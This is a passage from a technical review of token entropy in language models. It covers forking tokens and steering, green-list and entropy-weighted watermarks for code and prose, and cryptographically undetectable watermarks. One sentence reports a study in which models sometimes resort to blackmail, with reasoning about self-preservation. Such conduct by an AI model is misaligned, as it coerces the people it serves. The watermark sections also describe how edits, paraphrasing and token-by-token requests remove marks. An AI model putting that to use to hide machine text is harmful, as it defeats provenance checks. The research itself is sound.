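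One possible reason the better predictor is the worse trigger is that replacing a token has a more lasting effect where the small model was uncertain. There, both the original token and its replacement were plausible continuations, so the model is likely to follow the replacement. Where the model was confident in a different token, it may return to its original line within a few tokens. Nobody has tested this explanation.

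Replacing a small share of tokens achieves less in other settings. With a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing 3% of tokens closed only 21% of the gap in pass@8, and closing 91% of it took about 20% of tokens. On 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, replacing 5% of tokens raised accuracy from 22.5% to 37.1%, still far below the stronger model's 63.2%. Some of the improvement on maths may come from repairing repetitive text. In the example Shen and colleagues print, the small model alone falls into an endless loop. Replacements from a better model also bring in knowledge the small model lacks, so these results can't show how much steering the small model among its own options would achieve.

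### Steering before the answer is settled

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether a model is easier to steer while its answer is still undecided. They steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by changing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. For a given answer, they collected 500 solutions that ended in it and 500 that ended in a different one, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector. They then cut a solution off at some token, added the vector there and at every later token, and generated ten continuations. They measured how much more often these continuations reached the chosen answer than unsteered ones did.

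Their main example is a question about the profit or loss on a book. Steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss". From then on, steering almost never worked. Across all positions in this solution, the correlation between steering success and the model's own probability of reaching the correct answer was 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales.

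The result makes sense, but the evidence is slight. The study used one small model and only four examples for steering, and the correlation comes from a single solution. Zur and colleagues also use "undecided" to refer to uncertainty about the final answer, not next-token entropy. They measured this uncertainty by generating many continuations from each token.

### Uncertain does not mean decisive

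Entropy can be high when a model is choosing between interchangeable wordings that lead to the same answer. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. At some positions, entropy was high because the model split its probability between "company" and "company's", but the choice made no difference to the verdict.

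To filter out such cases, Pang and colleagues replaced the tokens at the five highest-entropy positions in an answer. They tried three alternative tokens at each position and generated ten continuations from each alternative. They counted a position as a fork if more than half of the continuations from at least one alternative reached a different verdict. The words that passed this test depended on how the model was trained. When the model was fine-tuned on human explanations and then trained with reinforcement learning, they were often specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". After reinforcement learning alone, they were more often general connecting words, such as "but" and "because".

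This test can remove false forks from a list of high-entropy tokens, but it can't find forks that were never on the list. It also has no control group of continuations from the original token. If the verdict was still undecided at that point, the continuations might have differed even with the original token.

Connecting words are only part of the high-entropy group in mathematics as well. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that the group also contains many fragments of formulas, such as "frac", "sqrt" and "theta". Some of this uncertainty may be more about notation than about where the argument goes next, although in one example a wrong symbol in an equation also had high entropy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews attempts to shorten reasoning by deleting tokens according to their entropy, and finds no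 agreement on what entropy measures. Some studies treat high-entropy tokens as the basic structure of the reasoning, while another found that removing them can improve accuracy. High entropy may also mean only that the model had too little training on the task.

The opposite problem is an error the model makes with confidence. Cui (2025), in *Beyond the Fork*, looked for such errors by comparing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, on more than 300,000 tokens from the hardest problems in MATH500. A dense group of tokens had near-zero entropy in the smaller model and a very high KL divergence from the larger one. Incorrect solutions contained more of these tokens than correct ones did.

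Many of these "silent errors" may not be errors. Cui ranks them by KL divergence divided by entropy, which favours tokens with entropy close to zero. The top of the ranking includes mathematical formatting, where the two models may follow different conventions. The words "To" and "First" are more interesting because they can commit a solution to a bad approach. Cui did not replace any of these tokens, so we can't tell from the study whether they caused the wrong answers. If some of them did, an intervention that acts only above an entropy threshold would not change them.

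### Measuring a token's effect by resampling

The direct way to measure a token's effect is to replace it with another token and let the model continue from there many times. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 on seven tasks in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They too define forking tokens by their effect, and consider only plausible alternative tokens.

They first have the model write an answer and record the probabilities of the possible tokens at each position. They then take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, and generate 30 continuations from each. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation. They average these answers at each position, giving more weight to those from more likely tokens, to get a distribution over final answers. Finally, they use a statistical model to look for positions where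 this distribution changes abruptly.

Some forks were where a reader would expect them. In a question about an actress, the model's choice between the first names "Mia" and "Robin" determined whether it reached the wrong answer or the right one. Others were at tokens that look trivial. In a maths problem, the model could follow the words "weekly consumption" with an opening bracket or with "by". The most common final answer was $3,528 after the bracket and $504 after "by", while the correct answer was 21. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such forks could arise when particular wordings are tied to different outcomes, so that an innocuous word makes one outcome more likely.

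The share of answers with at least one abrupt change varied widely by task. It was zero for a coin-flip puzzle, 7% for stories, 27% to 43% for the maths and question-answering tasks, and 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names. These shares are rough because each task had about 30 questions.

Forks can also occur at positions that an entropy threshold would skip. A 0.95/0.05 choice has an entropy of only 0.20 nats, well below the 0.672 threshold that Wang and colleagues used, but the 5% option is still likely enough for Bigelow and colleagues to test. If each token had a 1% chance of sending the text towards a different outcome, a 200-token answer would have only a 13% chance of avoiding all such tokens. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, the average chance of avoiding any token that would have greatly changed the distribution of final answers was between 13% and 33%, depending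 on the task.

These figures may overstate how abrupt the changes are. Bigelow and colleagues weight each sampled continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. A few likely continuations can therefore dominate the average.

The main obstacle is cost. Analysing a single answer took about a million tokens, or $2 at the time, and the whole study cost about $500. The number of tokens grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions to test and longer continuations from each. Sampling 30 continuations from every position of a 200-token answer takes about 600,000 tokens, even without trying alternative tokens at each position. For a 10,000-token reasoning trace, the same procedure would take about 1.5 billion.

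Testing whole sentences takes less compute than testing individual tokens, because a text has far fewer sentences. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this with a proper control. It generates 100 continuations that keep a given sentence and 100 in which the model writes a new one in its place, then computes the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. The model often writes much the same sentence again, in which case the comparison reveals little, so the paper adds a second measure that counts only replacements with a different meaning.

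Handwritten replacements are a poor substitute for text the model generates itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that their effects on a model's decisions were small and unstable by comparison. In scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, it also found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model did so, although they might look like the motive. In other tests, hints that the model never mentioned influenced its reasoning a little at a time, and the influence persisted after the researchers removed the hint. An influence spread over many tokens would not show up as a fork at any one of them.

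A model's activations may make it possible to estimate its final answers without generating continuations. Zur and colleagues trained a linear predictor to estimate the distribution of Llama's final answers from its activations at a single token. On held-out positions, the predictor's average KL divergence from the true distribution was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. A predictor that used another model's activations for the same text reached 0.19, which means much of the information is in the text itself. The test covered only ten questions from one dataset, and training the predictor still required resampling.

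## How do watermarks use high-entropy tokens?

A watermark works best on choices that hardly matter, such as "big" or "large", where a key can determine the word without harming the text. It doesn't need the tokens that decide an answer. A detector with the same key then checks whether the choices match the key more often than chance would explain. One token is too little evidence, so the detector has to combine many, and the evidence accumulates faster where the model is uncertain.

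### The green-list watermark

Most of the methods below adapt the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. To write each token, the software takes four steps:

1. It runs the preceding token through a hash function, which the provider can keep secret, and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. A setting γ fixes the green share, often at one half.
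3. The software adds the bias d, described earlier, to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

To test a text, a detector repeats the first two steps at every position and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who knows nothing of the lists should write green tokens at the rate γ. If G of the T tokens are green, the z-score gives the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

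z = (G − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))

A z-score above 4 occurs by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. With half the vocabulary green, a text of 200 tokens needs at least 129 green ones to exceed that score. The detector counts a repeated pair of tokens only once, because the same pair always gets the same colour, so repeats add no new evidence. The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt, so a social media company could run it independently.

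Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. Sixteen tokens are then enough for a z-score of 4. But half of all keys would forbid "Obama" after "Barack", even though it is almost always the next word. If the watermark only biases the model against red tokens, the model can still write one when it is nearly certain of it.

### How the green count depends on entropy

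Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure uncertainty with a quantity they call spike entropy. For a next-token distribution p and a constant m, it is

S(p, m) = Σᵥ p(v) / (1 + m p(v))

Large probabilities have large denominators, so the sum is smallest when one token has all the probability and largest when many tokens share it equally. The constant depends on the watermark's settings:

m = (1 − γ)(e^d − 1) / (1 + γ(e^d − 1))

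Their theorem says that if the average spike entropy of a text is at least S*, the expected number of green tokens is at least

T S* γe^d / (1 + γ(e^d − 1))

With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, m is about 0.76 and the bound is 0.88 × T × S*. The table compares this bound with the exact green rate, averaged over random green lists.

| Next-token distribution | Spike entropy | Green rate, lower bound | Green rate, exact |
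|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Two equal options | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Four equal options | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Very many equal options | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A token that the model is certain to choose is green half the time, as in unmarked text, so it carries no evidence of a watermark. When two tokens are equally likely, the choice between them carries only part of the possible evidence, because both are often on the same list.

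Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked the theorem on about 500 news-style texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the theorem predicts at least 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5, a z-score of 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Those it missed were all in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, and were typically passages where the model had reproduced human writing from memory.

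Some watermarks that don't use green lists also depend on entropy. *TextSeal* (2026) uses keyed sampling and proves a lower bound on its expected detection score that rises linearly with the entropy of the text.

### Why predictable text is hard to mark

When the next token is nearly certain, almost the only way to get more green tokens is to make the model write more wrong ones. Code shows this difficulty most clearly. In an example from *Invisible Entropy*, a model is almost certain to write "np" after "import numpy as". Suppose it gives "np" a probability of 99% and one alternative 1%. With a bias of 2, the token is green 51.7% of the time, averaged over keys, which is almost useless as evidence. A bias of 6 raises the green rate to 70%, but the model then writes the wrong token 21% of the time.

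Kirchenbauer and colleagues also point out that people and models complete predictable text in the same way, so there is little to tell them apart. No choice of bias can remove this difficulty.

In *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled watermarked code with an average spike entropy of 0.607, compared with 0.807 for the news texts. At a bias of 2, the theorem guarantees only about 107 green tokens in 200. That is a z-score of 1, which one in six unmarked texts would exceed.

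### Testing only the uncertain tokens

Much of the problem is that the test counts every token equally. In the earlier example, 40 of 200 tokens are uncertain and green 88% of the time, while the rest are green 50% of the time. This gives 15.2 more green tokens than expected in unmarked text. Dividing this excess by the standard deviation gives z = 15.2 / 7.07 ≈ 2.15 if the test counts all 200 tokens, and z = 15.2 / 3.16 ≈ 4.8 if it counts only the uncertain 40. The probability that unmarked text scores at least this high falls from 1.6% to less than one in a million.

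When a fifth of the tokens are uncertain, a detector that tests every token needs five times as much text to reach the same z-score as one that tests only the uncertain tokens. With these green rates, the first detector needs about 690 tokens of text for a z-score of 4, and the second needs about 140.

The 88% green rate is optimistic because it assumes that the green list always has about half the probability at an uncertain token. Most high-entropy positions are choices between two or three tokens, and a two-way tie gives a green rate of only 69%. With that rate at all 40 positions, z is 1.1 over the whole text and 2.4 over the uncertain tokens. Restricting the test to uncertain tokens still raises z by the same factor, but a short program may have too few of them to detect the watermark confidently.

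Lee and colleagues tested a thresholded watermark called SWEET on code. They compared how much working code survived at a given level of detection. They also compared detection rates, using the settings that detected best while losing about 10% of the problems the model could otherwise solve. With false positives below 5%, SWEET detected 84% of marked programs on HumanEval, 59% on MBPP (a second set of Python exercises), and 38% on DS-1000. The green-list watermark on every token detected 40%, 18% and 15%.

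SWEET did better at all four thresholds tested (0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2). As the threshold rose, the model solved more problems because the watermark affected less of the code. Detection improved up to a point and then declined, as too few tokens remained to test. The best thresholds were roughly between 0.3 and 0.9. If the unit is nats, as is likely, a choice between only two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69, so the thresholds of 0.9 and 1.2 exclude all such choices.

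These values don't carry over to other models. For a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions, Lee and colleagues had to search for a threshold between 0.01 and 0.2, because the model's entropies were much lower. They suggest running the model over existing code and calculating which threshold should give the highest z-score. For the original StarCoder this gave 0.82 to 0.87, which they recommend as a starting point for a search.

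### Weighting tokens by entropy

A threshold treats a token just above it the same as one far above it. Lu and colleagues replaced it with weights in a method called EWD, for entropy-based watermark detection. It changes only the detector. Each token gets a weight w that rises with its spike entropy, and the z-score becomes

z = Σ w (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w²)

where g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary z-score. If they are 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, it is SWEET's.

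Most of the gain comes from giving near-certain tokens less weight, and varying the weights among uncertain tokens adds little. Suppose 20 uncertain tokens are green 88% of the time and another 20 are green 69% of the time. Equal weights give a z-score of 3.6, and the best possible weights, which are proportional to each token's expected excess, give 3.8.

Lu and colleagues compared the three detectors on the same watermarked programs, generated by StarCoder with a bias of 2 on every token. For SWEET's detector, they chose the threshold from the median, mean and upper quartile of the entropies in human-written code. The table shows the share of watermarked programs that each detector found at two false-positive rates.

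| Detector | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
| SWEET | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| EWD | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

Weighting added little on HumanEval and more on MBPP. On basketball reports and news articles, which have higher entropy, all three detectors found nearly every watermarked text, so selection could barely improve detection.

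Lu and colleagues also estimated how often each detector would miss 200 tokens of typical code at a z-score threshold of 2: 84.6% of the time for the test on every token, 42% for SWEET and 33.3% for EWD. They used a spike-entropy threshold of 0.695, which corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 72% and 28%, and which left only 24 of the 200 tokens to test. They present the estimates as minimum miss rates, but the figures are closer to worst cases because they come from a lower bound on the green count.

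### Where selection helps less

The newest comparison on code is less favourable to SWEET. In *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) varied the strength of seven watermarks, plotted detection against the share of problems solved, and scored each method by the area under its curve. When the models sampled tokens at random, SWEET beat the plain green-list watermark in 8 of 10 comparisons across Python, Java and Go. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most likely whole sequence, the plain watermark beat SWEET in all 10.

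One possible reason is that beam search can look several tokens ahead for a sequence that is both likely and rich in green tokens, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe. With a bias on every token, the search can favor green tokens at more positions than with a bias on only a few. Yu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Selecting high-entropy tokens has also worked less well in prose. *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters in English, Chinese and Korean. At a 5% false-positive rate, SWEET detected more marked texts than the plain watermark in only two of the nine combinations of model and language, and EWD did so in three. With Llama-3.2-1B in English, the plain watermark detected 95% of marked texts and SWEET 85%. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model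 Rephrasing?* (2025) had a model rewrite passages of Dickens with a watermark, then looked for entropy thresholds that improved detection by more than 5% on at least half of 100 texts. Such thresholds existed for only some settings, and the gain never exceeded 20%.

The case for counting only high-entropy tokens is therefore strongest for code sampled at random. Prose has fewer near-certain tokens that add to the count while carrying little evidence, and an entropy threshold discards many tokens that still carry some.

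### The detector needs the model

The main objection to SWEET and EWD is that their detectors have to run the model, or a close substitute, to compute entropy. The provider must therefore either hand over the model, which might then leak, or do all the checking itself. Computing time is a smaller concern. In Lu and colleagues' test, detection took 0.04 seconds per text without entropy and 0.08 seconds with it, while generating the text took 9.5 seconds.

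The detector may also need the prompt, since a model's uncertainty about a token depends on all the text before it. Lu and colleagues replaced each original prompt with a generic instruction and repeated their MBPP test. The table gives the F1 scores at a 5% false-positive rate. F1 combines the share of marked programs that the detector finds with the share of flagged programs that are marked.

| Detector | Original prompt | Generic prompt |
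|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| SWEET | 0.765 | 0.580 |
| EWD | 0.830 | 0.600 |

Without the prompt, both methods lose about 70% of their advantage. Lu and colleagues reply that a teacher checking homework knows the question. This is fair for exams and assignments, but someone who finds a program online doesn't have the prompt.

A detector can measure entropy with a smaller model from the same family and lose little accuracy. Lee and colleagues watermarked code with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and detected the watermark almost as well with the 7-billion version. The two models share their training data, which may explain why their entropies agree. *Invisible Entropy* found that EWD's detection rate on HumanEval fell only from 78.0% to 74.5% when a 1-billion-parameter StarCoder replaced the 15.5-billion one.

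#### Predicting entropy with a small model

*Invisible Entropy* removes the language model from detection. It converts the preceding tokens back into plain text, which a small model turns into a list of numbers. A simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the next token's entropy is above or below the threshold. Together, the small model and classifier have 0.13 billion parameters. On HumanEval, the method detected 78.7% of marked programs at a false-positive rate below 5%, compared with 78.9% for SWEET using the full StarCoder, and StarCoder solved about as many problems with either method. On MBPP, the detection rates were 53.4% and 53.6%.

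Depending on the threshold, the classifier correctly labeled 81% to 87% of tokens on the MBPP test set and 67% to 76% on HumanEval, which it wasn't trained on. Always guessing "low entropy" would probably also score well, since most tokens in code are predictable. The classifier's mistakes do less harm than you might expect from its accuracy, because the same classifier determines where to place the mark and where to test for it. If it wrongly labels a position as high-entropy, the detector still tests it.

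The method mainly saves memory and removes the need for access to the language model. A full run on HumanEval took 100 seconds, compared with 111 for SWEET and 56 for the plain detector. With three runs and standard deviations of 7 and 11 seconds, the difference from SWEET could be noise. The classifier also reads the preceding text, so it is less clear that the method works without the original prompt than that it works without the model.

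*Invisible Entropy* also sets an entropy threshold for each text, starting high and lowering it in steps of 0.3. The software stops when a lower threshold would mark a larger share of tokens but produce fewer green ones, and keeps the previous value. This can work while the model is writing, because each threshold produces a different text, but *Invisible Entropy* doesn't explain how a detector with only the finished text would find the same threshold. In a fixed text with exact entropies, lowering the threshold can't reduce the number of green tokens, so the stopping rule would never apply. *CATMark* (2025) calculates its detection threshold from the text's entropies, but the detector has to run the model to get them.

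#### Syntax instead of entropy

Park and colleagues' method, STELA, uses a property of the language instead of the model's uncertainty. They label the words in 20,000 human-written documents per language by part of speech and count which labels follow which. The entropy of the next label, scaled between 0 and 1, measures how much freedom the grammar leaves. STELA multiplies both the bias and the token's weight in the test by this number. The detector needs only a table and a program that labels parts of speech.

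STELA detected more marked texts than the plain watermark in eight of the nine combinations of model and language, and its texts were similarly fluent. Its weakness is that grammar can allow many words where the facts allow only one. After "Barack", for example, many kinds of word are grammatical, but only one name is likely to be right. Park and colleagues judged quality mainly by how predictable the text was to another model, which would not reliably reveal a wrong name or date.

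The same substitution suits code, where the grammar is explicit. Yu and colleagues' own method biases only tokens that the programming language allows at that point. It doubles the bias for names and values, which have higher entropy on average than keywords and punctuation. Its detector weights tokens by these same categories and doesn't run the model. The method scored best in every comparison in their main tests, with both beam search and random sampling. *CODE ACROSTIC* uses a simpler table, a secret list of tokens that many different tokens can follow, and places its mark only after tokens on that list.

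#### Keeping a likely token green

*WaterMod* addresses the damage to the text, but its detector still needs access to the model because it recomputes the model's probabilities at every step. The method ranks the vocabulary from most to least likely and assigns alternate ranks to two lists, so the green list always contains one of the two most likely tokens. When entropy is low, the list with the top token is nearly always green. As entropy rises, the key selects the other list more often. On a Python benchmark, a small Qwen model using *WaterMod* solved 36.8% of problems and had a detection AUROC of 0.83, compared with 29.9% and 0.72 for the random split.

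The formula casts doubt on the detection scores. It divides entropy by its maximum, about 17 bits for a Qwen vocabulary, and raises the result to the power 1.2. For a tie between two tokens (1 bit), the list without the top token is therefore green only about 3% of the time. In the experiments the model always wrote the highest-scoring token, so most of the time the watermark favoured the token it would have written anyway. Unmarked text written the same way would score almost as high. The tests compare marked text with human writing, so they can't separate the watermark's effect from the model's ordinary habits.

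### What editing does to a selective mark

When a watermark depends on a few tokens, changes to those tokens matter more. In the example with 40 uncertain tokens and a z-score of 4.8, replacing seven of them at random, or 3.5% of the 200-token text, brings the expected score below 4. Edits spread evenly over the whole text would have to change about 35 tokens to have the same effect. The true numbers are somewhat lower because each token also determines the green list for the next one.

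In code, an editor can often change the same tokens that the model was free to choose. Lee and colleagues found that variable names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens, and that renaming all variables lowered SWEET's AUROC to about 0.8. *Invisible Entropy* reports an AUROC after renaming of about 0.9 for its own method and for EWD, less than 0.8 for SWEET, and less than 0.2 for the plain watermark. Removing the watermark would only lower the AUROC to about 0.5, so the plain watermark's score needs another explanation.

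Dependence on comments is an even larger weakness. *CODE ACROSTIC* watermarked HumanEval answers from a small DeepSeek model and then removed everything except the code. Detection rates fell from 87.2% to 16.5% for SWEET, from 87.2% to 20.7% for EWD, and from 85.4% to 34.8% for the paper's own method. The paper gives no false-positive rates for these figures, so the size of the fall is more informative than the levels. Most of the evidence of the watermark was evidently in the explanations around the code, which are ordinary prose and have much higher entropy than the code itself.

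Yu and colleagues used beam search and a Qwen model to test seven kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The table shows their combined score for detection and code quality after two of these kinds of edit.

| Method | No edit | Variables renamed | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.720 |
| SWEET | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.703 |
| EWD | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.680 |
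| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.869 | 0.837 | 0.736 |

The F1 scale makes these drops look smaller than they are. A detector that labels every text as watermarked scores 0.667 when half the texts are watermarked, and no score in the study is below 0.666. Scores near 0.67 therefore probably mean that almost none of the watermark is left. If so, renaming removes most of SWEET's signal but little of the plain watermark's, while removing comments badly damages all four watermarks.

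Watermarks in prose survive editing better. Park and colleagues replaced half the words in STELA's English texts with synonyms, and the best F1 stayed above 0.85. When Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrote texts from Llama-3.2-1B at its standard setting, the score fell from 0.953 to 0.813. *WaterMod*'s average z-score on school maths solutions fell from 14.89 to 9.95 when ChatGPT paraphrased them, still high enough to distinguish nearly all of them from human solutions. Part of that resilience may come from the model's usual token choices, since a paraphrase that keeps the calculations also keeps many of the model's top-ranked tokens.

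## How much entropy does an undetectable watermark need?

A green-list watermark changes the model's probabilities, so someone who collects enough text can detect it without the key. Keyed sampling, which draws its random numbers from a key, can avoid this. Cryptographers have designed versions whose output no efficient test can distinguish from the ordinary model's. These versions need entropy both to carry the watermark and to keep it hidden.

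### Gumbel watermarking

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, designed the best-known keyed sampler while working at OpenAI. It is the Gumbel-max sampler described earlier, except that it generates the Gumbel noise for every token in the vocabulary from a hash of the secret key and the last few tokens. A detector with the key regenerates the noise and looks up the values for the tokens in the text. These values are higher than average in marked text because the sampler favours tokens with high noise.

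In watermarked text, the chosen token's noise is higher than in unmarked text by an average of exactly the entropy, in nats. The watermark picks the token with the largest sum of noise and log-probability, and that sum averages about 0.58 whatever the probabilities are. The chosen token's noise is the sum minus log p, so it averages 0.58 plus the entropy, compared with 0.58 in unmarked text. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, so reaching a z-score of 4 takes about 55 tokens if every token is an even choice between two options, and about 1,450 if every token is a 0.97/0.03 choice.

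Repetition weakens Aaronson's watermark because the same noise recurs whenever the same few tokens do. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) describe his guarantee as holding only while no two outputs share a stretch of text of a certain length.

### Three meanings of "unchanged"

The weakest guarantee is that the watermark leaves each token's probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys. Suppose a story offers ten 50/50 choices between "big" and "large", always after the words "it was a very". A sampler that computes its noise from those four words picks the same adjective all ten times. Each choice is still 50/50 when averaged over keys, but an unmarked model would repeat one adjective all ten times in only one story in 512.

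Keeping the distribution of a whole response unchanged is harder. The software can do this by storing a long list of random numbers as the key and using a new number at each position. But if it reuses the list for the next response, the same prompt gives the same text. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that even with different prompts, the first word of every response would be biased in the same way. Storing many lists and picking one at random only delays the problem. With 1,000 lists, an observer has an even chance of seeing a list reused after about 38 responses, and the detector has to try every list.

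Researchers use "distortion-free" for two different guarantees. Tsur and colleagues apply it to average token probabilities, and Christ and Gunn apply it to single responses. Neither guarantee covers an observer who compares many responses.

Undetectability does. Christ and colleagues define it with a test program D, which can send any prompts it likes to two systems. The first is the original model. The second is either the same model again or the watermarked model with a random key k. D then outputs 0 or 1. The watermark is undetectable if, for every D that runs in polynomial time,

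|Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Watₖ) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

The security parameter λ sets the length of the key. "Polynomial time" means D's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of λ. An undetectable watermark can't lower the quality of the text by any measure that a program can compute efficiently, because D could use that measure to distinguish watermarked text from unwatermarked text.

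*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents two schemes. The practical one gives much more varied responses than an earlier distortion-free method, and a separate theoretical one has a proof of undetectability.

### Waiting for enough entropy

Christ and colleagues' watermark is undetectable if one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It treats text as a string of bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277. For each bit, it computes a number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1. The detector scores each 1 as ln(1/u) and each 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)). The average score per bit is 1 in unmarked text, and watermarking raises it by the bit's entropy, measured in nats.

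Each response needs new values of u, and the detector has to be able to recompute them from the text alone. The software manages this in three steps:

1. It writes the start of the response with ordinary randomness and adds up −log₂ p for the bits it draws.
2. When the total reaches λ, it fixes everything written so far as a seed.
3. It computes every later u from the key, the seed and the position.

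The detector has no record of where the seed ended, so it tries every possible endpoint. The chance that a new response has the same seed as any given earlier response is at most 2^(−λ), so the chance of a repeat is negligible even if an observer sends the same prompt a million times.

The running total in the first step is the empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability of the text the model wrote. Christ and colleagues prove that the detector finds the mark when the empirical entropy exceeds a constant times λ√L, where L is the length in bits. A later version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* argues that empirical entropy grows roughly in proportion to length. If so, it eventually exceeds this threshold, which grows only as √L.

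The published threshold is stricter than a practical detector needs. With λ at 128, the score would have to be 128 standard deviations above average. A practical version could collect 100 bits of entropy for the seed and then test at six standard deviations. At one bit of entropy per token, the seed would take about 100 tokens and detecting the mark another 1,270. Applying Gumbel noise to whole tokens would reach six standard deviations in about 120 tokens. The bitwise scheme needs more because most of the 17 bits in each token are nearly certain, so they add variation to the score without adding evidence. Christ and colleagues note that using shorter bit strings for common tokens would reduce the amount of text needed.

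*Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (Cai, Ding and Tao, 2025) tested a variant that also waits for a set amount of uncertainty before marking, using four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. When Llama's texts were paraphrased, the variant's detector had an AUROC of 0.91, while the original scheme's fell from 0.98 to 0.35. A score of 0.35 is worse than chance, so something besides the loss of the watermark must have affected it.

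### Why some entropy is necessary

If a model has only one possible answer, any change to it is visible. The same problem affects answers with a little entropy. A detector must flag almost no text written without the key, so the watermarked model has to give extra probability to the responses that the detector flags. A response with an empirical entropy of 10 bits or less has a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, so there are at most 1,024 such responses. If the watermark makes some of them more likely, an observer can detect the change by repeating the prompt many thousands of times and counting the responses.

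Christ and colleagues prove that, in general, if a scheme marks responses with up to t bits of empirical entropy, an observer can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. Ten bits give almost no protection, while at 100 bits the observer needs about 10³⁰ queries.

A model can have high average entropy even if most of its responses can't carry a watermark. Christ and colleagues describe a model that usually stops at once and occasionally writes a long random string. If it stops at once 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits, its average entropy is over 100 bits, but the empty responses can't be watermarked.

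The need for entropy also means that any undetectable watermark can be removed. A user who can choose how each response begins can request a text one token at a time, and a single token has too little entropy to mark. Christ and colleagues estimated that at 2023 prices, this would raise the cost of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to $960.

### Codes that look random

In the scheme above, changing one word in a seed changes every number computed from it. Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes to make undetectable watermarks robust. Like an ordinary error-correcting code, a pseudorandom code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair errors. The redundancy in an ordinary code forms a visible pattern, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell the codewords of a pseudorandom code from random strings.

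Their main construction uses secret parity checks. Each check names a few positions in a string of bits and holds if the number of 1s there is even. To make a codeword, the encoder picks a random string that passes every check and then flips some of its bits at random. The decoder counts how many checks still hold. In a random string, half of them do. If a fraction e of a codeword's bits are wrong, a check on t positions holds with probability

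1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2

If each parity check covers five positions and 10% of the bits are wrong, a check holds with probability 66%, and about 150 checks give a z-score of 4. If 30% of the bits are wrong, the probability falls to 50.5%, and the decoder needs about 150,000 checks to reach the same z-score.

Christ and Gunn give two proofs that the pattern is secret. Both assume that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard to solve, as cryptographers believe. One proof needs a particularly strong form of this assumption. The other adds a second assumption, which was false for the settings they first chose. They changed the settings after an anonymous reviewer pointed this out.

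To mark a text, the software draws a new codeword for each response and uses it to help choose each bit. Suppose the model assigns a 1 probability q, where q is at most one half. If the codeword has a 0, the software writes 0, and if it has a 1, the software writes 1 with probability 2q. The overall probability of a 1 is still q, and the text agrees with the codeword with probability 1/2 + q. The agreement rate is therefore 100% when q is one half, 53% when q is 0.03, and 50% when q is 0 and the bit is certain.

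A predictable token affects decoding in much the same way as an edit, and the code tolerates both. The detector treats the text as a codeword with errors. It needs neither the model nor the prompt, unlike the entropy-weighted detectors for green-list watermarks.

Christ and Gunn prove that the mark survives random changes to any fixed share of bits below one half. It also survives random deletion of any fixed share below 100%, if the text has high entropy and few repeated words. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee, that a small number of edits can't remove the mark even if the editor knows the key.

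### One bit per uncertain token

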